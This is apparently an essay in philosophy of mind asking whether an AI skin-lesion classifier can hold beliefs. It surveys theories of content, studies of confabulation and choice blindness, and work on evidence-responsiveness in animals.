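Mendelovici, in *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions*, also bases content on consciousness, but gives the thinker a larger part in determining it. When you think that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, you may have only a few words and a vague picture in mind, but you mean more than that. On Mendelovici's view, the rest belongs to your thought because you would spell it out and accept it if you asked yourself what you meant. Five minutes ago, when you weren't thinking about the tower, you already believed that it was in Paris, because you were disposed to accept that content as your own if it came to mind. Mendelovici calls this *self-ascription*.

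The model for this is the way people give meanings to objects. If you are explaining a robbery over dinner and let the salt shaker stand for the getaway car, it stands for the car only for you and anyone who goes along with you. Similarly, an engineer who takes the classifier's output to mean "malignant" gives it that meaning for herself, not for the classifier. Mendelovici allows that artificial systems without consciousness may have states that work much like beliefs, and even that these states represent things in a weaker sense, but they would still not be genuine beliefs.

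This amounts to an ownership condition on most of the contents of belief, but not a grounds condition, since the senior doctor accepts "the mole is malignant" as her own view without knowing what convinced her. Mendelovici argues that without this control over their contents, people could be to blame for beliefs completely foreign to them. But we could excuse a man for a belief he had no way of recognizing and still say what it was about. The salt shaker comparison is not decisive either. Someone has to give the shaker its meaning because nothing else connects it with the car, whereas malignant moles regularly cause the classifier's state.

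### Caring about being wrong

In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, an interview with Costas Pagondiotis, the American philosopher John Haugeland explains his view that content depends on responsibility. Haugeland introduced the term *original intentionality* for aboutness that does not come from something else that already has it. A pathology report has only *derivative* intentionality, because its meaning comes from people. He holds that nothing can be about the world unless it can be right or wrong in a way that depends on the world.

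Haugeland's main example is science. A theory allows only some experimental results, and when careful experiments produce others, scientists have to find out what went wrong. Haugeland says that someone who didn't "give a damn" about such conflicts could not be a scientist. Usually a few corrections are enough, but sometimes scientists must be prepared to give up the whole theory. He is confident that computers cannot take responsibility in this way. When a biopsy contradicts the classifier, the engineers may care and retrain it, but the classifier itself doesn't care. Its verdict would have only the derivative kind of aboutness, like the report.

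Of the philosophers discussed here, Haugeland comes closest to making content depend on reasons, because people who care whether they are right will look at the evidence again when something conflicts with it. But in the interview he claims only that the readiness to give up a whole theory is necessary, at least sometimes and in some people, for the kind of original intentionality that, as far as we know, sets humans apart. That leaves room for a simpler kind in animals.

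An example of Haugeland's, which Toribio (2008) quotes in *Normativity*, suggests that he would not expect much from that simpler kind. A species of bird has evolved to avoid yellow butterflies, most of which are poisonous where it lives. A healthy bird rejects a yellow butterfly that happens to be harmless. Haugeland denies that the bird has mistaken it for a poisonous one, because the bird's response can only mean what normally triggers it, and this butterfly is yellow.

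Toribio thinks the bird has made a mistake, even though nothing in it has malfunctioned. Someone who falls down the stairs because an optical illusion makes twelve steps look like ten has also made a mistake, though her eyes may be working perfectly. Toribio contrasts the bird with Joe, a trained logician who knows that London is larger than Paris, learns from a reliable source that Paris is larger than St. Louis, and announces that St. Louis is larger than London. We can ask Joe for his reasons and tell him he should have done better, but we can't do either with the bird.

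This seems right, and it shows that we need to appeal to the ability to consider reasons to explain why Joe is at fault, but not to explain how a creature can be wrong about a butterfly. Haugeland could still ask why the bird's state means "poisonous" and not just "yellow", a question much like Searle's about water and H2O.

### Content from information and function

Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan tried to answer questions of this kind without mentioning consciousness or responsibility. Dretske began with the kind of information that smoke carries about a fire. Such information cannot be false, since smoke from a stage machine does not carry the information that anything is burning. But a belief can be false, so he added that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. His example is a bacterium whose internal magnets steer it toward magnetic north. If someone moves it from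 the northern to the southern hemisphere, where magnetic north lies partly upward, the magnets will steer it toward the surface and so misrepresent the direction of safe water.

For Millikan, a mechanism's *proper function* is roughly whatever its earlier versions did that explains why it still exists. The birds' ancestors survived because avoiding yellow butterflies kept them from being poisoned. A follower of Millikan can therefore say that the bird's state means "poisonous", and that the bird is wrong about the harmless butterfly. Some theorists who also appeal to functions would still say it means "yellow", since yellow is what the bird's eyes detect. *Searle and the "deep unconscious"* uses Millikan's theory against Searle because the theory defines intentionality without referring to consciousness.

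History also helps with the *disjunction problem*. As Toribio explains, a cow may cause the thought "cow", but so may a horse seen in the dark. If a thought meant whatever caused it, this one would mean "cow or horse in the dark", and someone who had it on seeing a horse at night would not be mistaken. On a theory of functions, the thought means "cow" if it was cows that made such thoughts useful.

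The classifier also has a history. During training, a program repeatedly adjusted its connections to bring its output closer to the labels on the photographs. If the labels came from biopsies, the state that now produces the verdict probably survived because it correlated with malignancy, which is a reason to say that it represents malignancy. If they came from dermatologists' opinions, it may instead represent what dermatologists would call malignant. If doctors had circled worrying moles in ink before photographing them, some of the classifier's success in training might be due to the ink, and the state's content would be less clear. So these theories can answer Searle's question, but to apply the answer we have to know how the network was trained.

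Dretske thought that learning could give a state a function that no designer had given it. This offers a reply to the objection that the classifier's functions come from its engineers, which would make its content derivative. The engineers decided what to reward, but they did not assign a function to each internal state. Breeders also decide which sheepdogs to breed, and we don't conclude that a sheepdog's perceptions have content only for the breeder. Those who accept the theory must also accept a stranger consequence, that an exact copy of the network formed by accident would classify moles just as well, but its states would be about nothing because they would have no history.

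On these theories, the classifier's state can be about the mole. But it lacks the connected set of indicators that Dretske required for belief.

### Dennett and the thermostat

In *Intentional Systems*, Daniel Dennett (1971) approaches belief from the standpoint of someone trying to predict what something will do. He describes three ways of predicting a chess computer. We could take the *physical stance* and trace the electricity through its circuits, or take the *design stance* and work through its program, assuming that nothing breaks. The best chess computers of the time were too complicated for either method. An opponent did better to take the *intentional stance* and ask which move would be most sensible, given the computer's goals and its information about the board. People take this stance toward animals too. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, we know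 which way it will go.

Dennett called doubts about whether the computer *really* has beliefs "misplaced", because he was claiming only that we can predict it by treating it as though it did. In "True Believers" (1981), he went further and said that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. He also distinguished opinions, which require language, from beliefs, which require neither consciousness nor access to grounds.

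A common objection is that this implies that thermostats have beliefs. We can predict that a thermostat will turn on the heating by saying that it wants the room to be at twenty degrees and believes the room is colder. If being predictable in this way is enough for belief, the word no longer seems to mean very much.

Dennett's 1971 paper suggests one reply, that the intentional stance is useful when we can assume a system is well designed and other ways of predicting it are impractical. A thermostat is easy to predict from its design, so we gain nothing by talking about its beliefs. But this makes belief depend on how much the observer knows. A chess computer would stop being a believer for any engineer who could follow its program, although nothing about the computer had changed. Dennett accepted that something is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategy for predicting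 it. This is reasonable for a method of prediction but odd as an account of what it is to believe something.

Dennett gives a better reply in "True Believers." He allows that a thermostat has something like beliefs, but of the poorest kind. Its states have so little to do with temperature in particular that the same device, connected to a water tank, would regulate the water level instead. As we give it more ways of sensing and heating the room, it becomes harder to move to another job without rebuilding it, and we have more reason to say that its states are about this room and its temperature. Dennett does not think that belief begins at any particular point along the way. On this account, the difference lies in the system and its connections to the world, and doesn't depend on what the observer happens to know.

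By this standard the classifier is a mixed case. Its connections fit the appearance of skin so closely that nobody could use it to regulate a water tank without retraining it. But it only turns what it detects into a number, and saying that it wants to be right and believes the mole is malignant doesn't help us predict what it will do next. Dennett could grant it a belief in the sense that a thermostat has one, but most people mean much more than that when they say the young doctor believes the mole is malignant.

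## When people cannot cite their grounds

People have beliefs, whether or not thermostats and image classifiers do, so the grounds condition has to fit people. Under that condition, a believer must be able to consider or cite reasons. Yet people forget what convinced them, go on believing things after the evidence has been discredited, and sometimes sincerely explain a judgment in a way that has little to do with how they reached it. Philosophers mostly use such cases to ask when a belief is justified, and psychologists use them to ask how well people know their own minds. We can also use them to find out how much of the grounds condition people meet.

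### Forgetting the source

In "Internalism Exposed" (1999), Alvin Goldman describes Sally, who read about the health benefits of broccoli in the science pages of the *New York Times*. She still believes broccoli is good for her, but she has forgotten the article and has come across no other evidence. Goldman thinks her belief is still justified. He uses the example to argue against *internalism*, the view that whatever justifies a belief must be available to the believer when she reflects. If Sally had read the same claim in a disreputable tabloid and forgotten the source, everything might seem the same to her now, but Goldman thinks her belief would be unjustified.

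Internalists have replied that Sally does have a reason for her belief, because she seems to remember that broccoli is healthy and knows that her memory is usually good. Neither side doubts that she has the belief. She puts broccoli in her shopping basket and tells her children to eat it. If we denied that she believes it is healthy, we would have to say that she stopped believing this on the day she forgot about the newspaper, even though she went on buying, saying and expecting the same things.

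Gilbert Harman argues in *Change in View* (1986) that it is sensible to forget in this way. People have limited memory and time, and keeping a record of the evidence for every belief would clutter the mind. Harman therefore rejects the rule that we should drop a belief whenever we can no longer connect it with an adequate justification. If we followed it, we would have to give up most of our beliefs about geography and history. He thinks we should drop a belief when we have positive reason to think our grounds for it were bad. Sally can follow this advice. If her doctor tells her that most newspaper stories about vegetables rest on poor studies, she may wonder whether hers did too. So she can consider reasons for and against her belief, even though she can't cite the one that produced it.

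### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Sometimes people learn that their grounds were bad and keep the belief anyway. In an example of Harman's, a student called Karen receives aptitude test results suggesting that she is good at music and bad at history. Her grades had been the other way around, so she concludes that the history course must have been easy. A few days later she learns that the results were someone else's. She may still think that the history course was easy, because she has not kept track of how she came to think so.

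Harman had actual experiments in mind. In 1975 the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. They told some students that they had got 24 out of 25 right and others that they had got only 10, regardless of how they had done. Then they explained that the scores were invented. The students who had heard the good score still rated their own ability higher than the other students rated theirs. When the experimenters also explained how a first impression can survive such a correction, most of the effect disappeared.

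A student who hears that she is good at this task may remember times when friends confided in her and decide that she understands people. She still has these thoughts after the experimenter tells her the score was false. If this is what happened, the students had found new reasons for their belief, though they would not have looked for them without the false score.

More recent studies have found that people are better at giving up false beliefs than this suggests. *Unringing the bell* (2024) followed up an experiment that had led many participants to believe in an event that never happened to them. Before the researchers revealed this, 52% believed that the event had happened. Immediately afterwards only 6.8% did, and three days later 8 of the 101 people who answered a follow-up still believed it. People lost the false memories more slowly than the beliefs. *Debriefing works* (2023) reports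 a similar pattern for invented news stories. A week after learning that the stories were false, some people still seemed to remember them, but mostly without believing them. In *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* (2012), doctored videos convinced people that they had performed actions they had not. When the researchers told them about the doctoring, their belief in the fake actions fell to the level for actions that the videos had never suggested, but their false memories did not weaken as completely. In *Does Exonerating an Accused Researcher Restore the Researcher's Credibility?* (2015), participants also thought better of an accused researcher again after learning that he had been cleared.

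It is unclear why the students with the invented scores were more stubborn. Perhaps a flattering score prompts more of a search for supporting memories than an invented event does. The false-memory studies give a clear example of representation without belief, since a person can vividly picture doing something they no longer believe they did. We might call the eight people who still believed in the invented event unreasonable, but they certainly had a belief.

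### Norman and Mr. Truetemp

The American philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined a man called Norman who, unlike Karen and Sally, never had any grounds. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects, but he has no evidence that clairvoyance is possible or that he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. BonJour thought this belief was irrational because Norman has no reason to think it true. He intended the case as an objection to reliabilism, the view that a reliable process can be enough to justify a belief.

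Keith Lehrer's Mr. Truetemp is in much the same position. A surgeon has secretly put a tiny device in his head that measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so often, but he never checks a thermometer and accepts the thoughts without reflecting on them. At one point he correctly thinks that it is 104 degrees. Lehrer denied that Mr. Truetemp knows this, since Mr. Truetemp has no idea whether such thoughts are correct.

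BonJour and Lehrer both assume that the characters in their examples accept what comes into their heads. They have to, because reliabilism is a theory about which beliefs are justified or amount to knowledge, and Norman would not be a counterexample to it if he had no belief about the President. So two of the philosophers who have most insisted that justified belief requires access to reasons rely on examples of people who believe things without such access.

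But describing such beliefs in a story doesn't prove that they are possible. If most of us suddenly thought that the President was in New York, we would wonder where the thought came from and probably dismiss it. Whether Truetemp believes that it is 104 degrees depends on details that Lehrer leaves open. If he takes off his jacket, warns his neighbor about the heat, and is astonished when a thermometer shows 60, it is hard to say what his belief lacks. If he does none of this and the number merely runs through his head like a tune, he probably doesn't believe it. We don't need to ask whether he can cite his grounds in either case.

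Norman can presumably consider reasons too, and would think again if he saw the President on live television from Berlin. BonJour describes another clairvoyant, Samantha, who still believes that the President is in New York even though newspapers and television all place him in Washington. She is right, and the reports are part of an official hoax. BonJour calls her irrational, but he does not suggest that she has stopped believing.

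### Stockings and nightgowns

Norman cannot say why he believes what he does, but other people give reasons that are wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the American psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that this happens often. Under the pretense of a consumer survey, they asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the interviewer asked why, nobody mentioned its position. When he asked whether the position could have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it, and many seemed to think that they had misunderstood him or that he was mad. Position also affected the choices of 378 people who compared four different nightgowns. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that shoppers look along a row from left to right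 and put off choosing until the end.

In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Memorizing the pairs doubled how often students gave the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. But they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. For some words, however, far more students reported an effect than the pairs could have influenced.

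Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain their choices by judging what would plausibly lead someone to make them, not by looking back at what went on in their own minds. A woman asked why she enjoyed a party may say that she liked the people there, because that is why people generally enjoy parties. The only private information she uses may be that none of her enemies came. Her explanation may well be right, but a stranger could have guessed it. As evidence, Nisbett and Wilson report that people who had only read descriptions of the experiments made much the same mistakes about what would influence them as the participants did.

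Explanations like these are a form of *confabulation*. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti 2017) defines confabulation as a sincere explanation that lacks a basis in the relevant evidence, from someone who does not know some of the main causes of what she is explaining. Bortolotti imagines three shoppers who all choose the pair of stockings on the right and say that it was the brightest. Sylvia did choose it because she believed it was the brightest, so she reports her reason correctly even though her belief is false. Roberto chose it because of its position and thought of the brightness only when asked. Swati also chose it because of its position, but she takes the question as a request to justify her choice and looks for something to say in its favor. Bortolotti thinks that most of the real shoppers were like Roberto, but admits that some may have been like Sylvia or Swati.

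If position made the stockings look brighter to Sylvia, she is ignorant of a cause of her ground, as most of us are when we can't explain why a color looks as it does. Nobody in the experiment thought that lying on the right was evidence of quality, so position was never anyone's ground. Of the three shoppers, only Roberto misreports his grounds. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly objects that skeptics about introspection confuse what causes a decision process with the process itself, and confuse introspection with remembering and reasoning about the decision afterwards. This is a good reason not to blame the shoppers for leaving out position, but it doesn't excuse Roberto's claim that brightness decided the matter, since brightness played no part.

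We also learn little from the experiments about how often people are like Roberto. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that people could be right to say other things had mattered more. They did not claim that people could never report their reasons accurately. The psychologist Peter White thought he had refuted Nisbett and Wilson, but *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reanalyzed his data and found no evidence for his idea that people report more accurately when they remember the events in question.

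### Defending a choice one did not make

The shoppers knew which stockings they had chosen, but *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reported an experiment in which people seemed not to know what they had chosen. The researchers showed 120 people in Sweden fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed them the chosen picture and asked why they had chosen it. Three times, he used a card trick to hand over the other picture instead.

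Of 354 such switches, people noticed 13% immediately and no more than 26% in all. When they missed a switch, they usually explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected. Judges who did not know which choices were real rated these explanations as no less confident, detailed or emotional than explanations of real choices. Some people mentioned features that only the wrong face had. For example, a man who had picked a blonde might say that he liked her dark hair. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the picture they were holding. The researchers called the effect *choice blindness*.

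Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tested choice blindness for political opinions before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. Magicians posing as pollsters asked 56 people in Buenos Aires about twelve political statements, secretly switched the questionnaire for one with some answers reversed, and asked for reasons. People noticed 40% of the altered answers they had to justify, and when they noticed one, they assumed they had made a mistake. In a much larger online version, participants missed 55% of 4,848 altered answers.

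But they hardly changed how they planned to vote. When the pollsters told people in the street that their answers favored the candidate they opposed, none switched candidates. Online, 5% of those with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of those with unaltered ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (An earlier Swedish study found that voting intentions did shift.) People were also less confident in the altered answers, including those they did not correct, so they seem to have kept something of their original opinions.

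Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, found clearer evidence of this. They asked 88 people to rate how likable twenty faces were on a ten-point scale, then changed three of each person's ratings by three points. People noticed 40.5% of the changes. When they missed a change, they wrote down reasons for a rating they had never given. Later the researchers told them that some ratings had been changed, without saying which, and asked for the original ones. People gave the altered rating in only about 3% of cases, and in 84.5% they came within a point of the original. They may have judged the faces again instead of remembering their ratings, but if so, their opinions had changed very little.

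People may also be less blind to their choices than they appear. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues (2014) asked 87 German students to choose between classroom chairs and then showed them the wrong one. Only about 10% objected at the time, but more than half reported the switch in a questionnaire afterwards. The questionnaire included a statement that some participants had seen altered choices, which may have prompted some of these reports.

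Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, looked for signs that people notice when their choices have been switched but say nothing. They asked 41 people to choose between photographs on a computer and switched eight of each person's choices. Participants mentioned 56% of the switches at the time. When they looked at all the pairs again afterwards, they picked out 84% of the switched ones. The ten people who had never objected still identified almost seven of their eight switches on average, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, also grew larger when the wrong picture appeared, whether or not the participants mentioned it.

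The results were less clear in a second experiment, which used faces. Its 23 participants later identified only 29% of the switches they had not mentioned, although their pupils again grew larger. Grassi and colleagues point out that people are bad at remembering unfamiliar faces. They also grant that their results may not apply fully to card tricks, where a person may trust the picture in her hand over her memory. People can also make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected a face they had wanted when they had reached it through a wrong movement.

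People probably know their own choices better than the original experiment suggested, but they are still good at defending choices they did not make. Eight of the ten people who never objected told Grassi and colleagues that they had given reasons for the wrong picture. They knew it was the wrong one, so they were closer to playing along than to confabulating.

### When people report their reasons accurately

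If Nisbett and Wilson were right, people should explain their own choices no better than a well-informed observer could. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested this in five studies with 1,144 Americans. They asked people to make 100 choices between two homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards people said how much each attribute had mattered to them.

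To check these reports, the researchers worked out from each person's choices how much weight she had given each attribute. In the simplest model, she scores each home from 0 to 1 on each attribute, multiplies each score by that attribute's weight, and adds up the results. Suppose only size and kitchen quality matter, and Home A is large with a bad kitchen, while Home B is smaller with a good one.

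| Home | Size | Kitchen | Total with weights of 0.8 for size and 0.2 for kitchen | Total with weights of 0.2 for size and 0.8 for kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

Someone who cares mostly about size will choose A, and someone who cares mostly about the kitchen will choose B. A single choice reveals little, but after a hundred choices a computer can find the weights that fit best. Morris and colleagues also allowed for shortcuts, such as deciding by a single attribute, giving equal weight to everything that matters, or noting only which home is better on each attribute, not by how much. This improved on earlier research, which had assumed that everyone weighs everything up, when only 40% of these participants did.

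The researchers measured how closely each person's reported weights matched the weights the researchers had inferred, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relation. The average was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. It was 0.57 when people chose between movies and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. About half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them only lowered the averages to 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate about their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified every shortcut they had or had not used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

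This is much better than many psychologists expected. When Morris and colleagues described the task to 147 decision scientists, the average prediction for homes was 0.44, and only three people predicted 0.80 or higher. The researchers also paid other people to study all of a participant's choices and work out how she had made them. These observers earned more if they were accurate, but their averages were about 0.17 lower than the participants' for homes and 0.25 lower for movies. So the participants were not merely giving the explanation that any sensible person would have guessed. They may have used general knowledge about themselves rather than introspection, as when someone remembers that she has always hated small apartments. But people with more experience of choosing homes or movies were no more accurate, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

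These results are compatible with the experiment on stockings. Morris and colleagues told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, then asked them only about attributes listed in a table. The table did not include a home's position on the screen, and participants could have favored the home on the right without knowing it. The researchers say that people may be less aware of attributes that are less explicit. The young dermatologist who goes through a checklist is much like these participants, and can probably give an accurate account of her reasons. Her senior colleague looks at the mole without a list, so we can infer less about her from the study.

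### The parity argument

Suppose someone says that the image classifier does not believe its verdict because it can't correctly cite what led to it. We can reply by applying the same standard to people:

1. If believing something required being able to cite correctly what led one to it, people would not believe many things that they plainly do believe.
2. So believing something does not require this.
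3. So a system's inability to cite correctly what led to its verdict does not show that it has no belief.

This is the *parity argument*. Sally and the senior dermatologist are better examples for premise 1 than the stockings, because someone choosing between identical objects may just pick one without having much of an opinion about it. The dermatologist, by contrast, is ready to send a patient for surgery based on her diagnosis. Morris and colleagues give us reason not to say that people are usually wrong about their reasons, but premise 1 doesn't depend on that claim, since a few clear cases are enough to refute a requirement on every belief.

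A defender of the grounds condition could weaken it to require only that a believer be able to cite what moved her in many cases. The other cases would be exceptions, as Brandom says of the chicken sexer's beliefs. The people who chose homes seem to meet this requirement, and a system that always got its reasons wrong would not. The parity argument does not refute this version, because it relies on people who are right about their reasons some of the time. But suppose a brain injury leaves a woman's judgment intact and makes all her explanations of it wrong. She says that the bank closes at five because the moon is full, though the sign on the door convinced her. She gets there at half past four and is surprised to find it closed. It would be strange to say that she no longer believes anything about the bank.

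The parity argument removes one reason for denying that the classifier has a belief, but it gives no reason to think the classifier has one, since things without beliefs, such as stones, can't explain themselves either.

### Reasons one would stand behind now

The obvious reply to the parity argument is that nobody should have proposed the requirement it rejects. On Boyle's account, to ask someone "why do you believe that?" is to ask what she thinks supports her belief now, not how she came to have it. Sally can say that she must have read about broccoli somewhere reliable. The student with the invented score can describe how well she understands her friends, and the shopper can point to the knit of the stockings. The senior dermatologist can cite her record. Even Norman can consider what others tell him about the President, although he has no reason of his own to offer.

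This makes the grounds condition much more plausible, and it fits what we usually want from one another. A doctor who asks a colleague why she suspects melanoma is more interested in whether the suspicion is right than in how she came to have it. Bortolotti also distinguishes explaining a choice from justifying it, but adds that when people decide rationally, the reasons that move them should at least partly reflect what they consider good reasons.

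A standard that requires only giving reasons would count fluent rationalizers as believers. People in the Swedish experiment defended the face they had rejected as confidently as the one they had chosen. Those in the study by Sagana and colleagues gave reasons for ratings that were not theirs, and soon afterwards returned to ratings close to their own. If giving reasons were enough for belief, they would have briefly held opinions that they probably never held. The standard would also attribute beliefs to anything that could produce enough plausible reasons, including a language model that could defend whatever answer it had just given.

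We also can't treat rationalizing as a sign that the belief is missing. Bortolotti describes Henry, whose memory is impaired after brain damage. He says he has been married for four months, when it has been thirty years. Asked how he can already have four children, he replies that they are adopted, which is false. He has invented this to fit his earlier claim, but he sincerely believes it.

A defender could answer that standing behind a reason takes more than producing one. Perhaps the person must also be ready to give up the belief, or at least become less sure of it, if the reason turns out to be bad. Suppose we use a microscope to show the shopper that all four pairs have the same knit. If she says, "Then I suppose they're all the same," the knit had become a reason she stood behind, even if it had nothing to do with her original choice. Someone who was just playing along with the experimenter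 would have no opinion to give up.

But this stricter requirement excludes some beliefs that people clearly have. In psychologist Jonathan Haidt's experiment, which Bortolotti discusses, people read about a brother and sister who secretly sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, and feel closer afterwards. Most people said this was wrong. Some explained that the pair might have a child or damage their relationship, although the story rules out both. People struggled to find other reasons, but they still did not decide that it was all right. They may have thought that incest is simply against the rules and needs no further reason. This explanation is less plausible for another of Bortolotti's examples, in which a company director prefers Tim to Arya because of a bias she is unaware of. She says that he has more experience. If we show her that their experience is the same, she may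 say that he seemed more confident, and if we play her the interview recordings, she may give yet another reason. She does not stand behind any of these reasons in the stricter sense, but she certainly believes that Tim is the better candidate, and she has given him the job.

The defender could say that the director does believe this, but badly, and that a believer only has to be *able* to change her mind when her reasons fail, even if something sometimes stops her. This would count the director as a believer, since she presumably changes her mind about other things, and would exclude the mere rationalizer. But if belief depends on whether the shopper's opinion would change when she saw the stockings under the microscope, it is no longer clear why she has to be able to talk about the knit.

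## Responding to evidence without reflecting on it

If what matters is whether looking through the microscope would change the shopper's opinion, belief may require only responsiveness to evidence, whether or not the believer can think about that evidence. In *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, Flores calls a view of this kind orthodox in philosophy. As Flores states it, anyone who believes *p* has the capacity to update that belief rationally in response to relevant evidence.

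### Recognizing a reason and reacting to it

We can split this capacity into recognizing reasons and reacting to them, as the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza did for actions in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), a book about moral responsibility. A man who is terrified of flying may recognize that he will miss his sister's wedding unless he takes the plane, and still be unable to board. Fischer and Ravizza required more of recognition than of reaction. A responsible person must recognize reasons in a pattern that makes sense, so that if a ticket price of a thousand dollars would strike her as a reason to stay at home, two thousand would too. But it is enough that she would act on such a reason in some circumstances.

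Recognizing what the evidence shows and believing it usually go together. When you see that the fruit bowl is empty, you don't have to take a further step to stop believing that there is fruit in it. But a person can recognize what the evidence shows without believing it, like Marcus's man, who admits what the CIA's evidence shows about his wife but can't believe it. In an animal, "recognizing" has to mean something less than admitting, but the evidence must at least register as bearing on the matter, for example by making the animal hesitate or look again.

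We also have to say which evidence must make a difference, since almost everything reacts to something. A believer need not respond to evidence it can't take in. In Helton's *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It* (2020), for example, someone who can't read Mandarin has no duty to change her mind because of a Mandarin text. Some of the evidence a creature can take in should be able to count against *p* as well as for it, and stronger evidence should have at least as much effect as weaker evidence of the same kind. It also seems reasonable to require that the evidence can arrive by more than one route. A hen that believes there is grain in the barn should be able to lose that belief by finding the trough empty or by watching the farmer carry the sack away.

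The image classifier does poorly by this standard. It gives different photographs different scores, but it cannot use a biopsy result or the patient's history to revise its score for this mole. Engineers can retrain it on the biopsy result, which changes how it scores later photographs.

### The gazelle at the waterhole

Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, argue that animals are believers that respond to reasons. They ask whether an animal's own representations of its situation guide it, and whether it forms them in response to evidence. They don't treat efficient behavior as enough for rationality. Starlings save energy by walking to nearby food and flying to food farther away, but an addict who gets as much of his drug as possible is efficient too. Helping a living thing survive isn't enough either, because plants would then count as rational.

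Melis and Monsó give the example of a thirsty gazelle. She arrives at a waterhole, looks around, sees no predators and comes to believe that it is safe to drink. Then something rustles in the bushes, and she replaces this belief with its opposite and runs. She has treated the rustle as a reason without thinking of it as a reason. Melis and Monsó call this *unreflective responsiveness*, and they think there is plenty of evidence that animals have it. Rhesus monkeys decline memory tests when they can't remember the answer, and great apes double-check where food is when a lot is at stake or when looking takes little effort.

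*Reflective responsiveness* also requires the subject to identify the evidence as evidence and assess it in thought. When someone asks Bill why he believes that a rail strike won't go ahead, he answers that he heard on the radio that the workers' demands had been met. He understands that this news, unlike the weather forecast, is relevant and makes the strike much less likely. Reflecting on evidence in this way is different from thinking hard. *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively* (Melis and Blakey, 2025) gives the puzzle of a runner who passes the person in second place. Many people say that she is now first, and it takes a moment's thought to see that she is second, but you can work this out without asking yourself how good your evidence is.

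Melis and Monsó look at how an animal loses its beliefs to find out whether it can reflect in this sense without language. The rustle is an *overriding defeater*, since it supports the opposite of what the gazelle believed. An *undermining defeater* shows only that a source of evidence is unreliable. Suppose a hiker reads on a sign that a spring is safe to drink, and then learns that a prankster has been moving the signs. She has lost her reason for thinking the water is safe, but she has no new reason to think it is unsafe. Melis and Monsó argue that to respond properly she must identify the sign as her evidence and judge that it may be misleading, which are the two marks of reflection. If an animal without language can do the same, it reflects.

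An animal might also stop following an unreliable source because it is tired of being disappointed. Melis and Monsó therefore suggest watching what the animal does the first time it meets the source in a new setting. If it refuses to follow that source but still follows a reliable one, it has probably recognized the first as unreliable.

### Alarm calls and magnifying lenses

Nobody had published a test designed for this purpose when Melis and Monsó wrote, so they relied on experiments with other aims. In one, the primatologists Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth repeatedly played a recording of a vervet monkey's call announcing another group when no other group was there. The listeners learned to ignore her, but not other callers. They then quickly dismissed a different call of hers, used in aggressive encounters with other groups. Melis and Monsó treat the second call as a new setting,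 though they concede that the listeners paid her less attention rather than ignoring her altogether.

In another experiment, chimpanzees chose between a large grape behind a lens that made it look small and a small grape behind a lens that made it look large. Every chimpanzee learned to get the large one. Melis and Monsó think it more likely that the chimpanzees understood that a grape merely *looked* big than that they had only learned the rule "choose the smaller to get the bigger". Chimpanzees usually need hundreds of trials to learn rules like that. The chimpanzees did worse when a mirror made one group of grapes look more numerous, although some passed that test too.

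O'Madagain, Helming and colleagues (2022) also used lenses in *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*. Eighteen apes looked through windows into two boxes and chose the one with the bigger reward. The experimenter then turned the boxes to show a second window. In some trials the second view agreed with the first, and in others a lens made the smaller reward look bigger. Before making a final choice, the apes could look into the boxes from above, and they did this more often when the two views conflicted. So did 66 five-year-olds, but 64 three-year-olds looked slightly more often when the views agreed.

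This kind of checking has simpler explanations. In an earlier experiment, apes bent down to look into tubes when they hadn't seen where the food went. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* points out that they may have been following a simple search strategy, which doesn't require thinking about what they know. Hesitation might also work as a cue to start searching. O'Madagain and colleagues reply that the apes in their study looked in exactly the right place rather than searching at random. This is weak support, since the warm-up trials had already accustomed the apes to looking into the boxes. The order in which participants looked is better evidence. When the views conflicted, they were more likely to look first into the box that the second view had given evidence against. If they had been thinking only about what they had just seen, a conflict with the first view should have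 made no difference.

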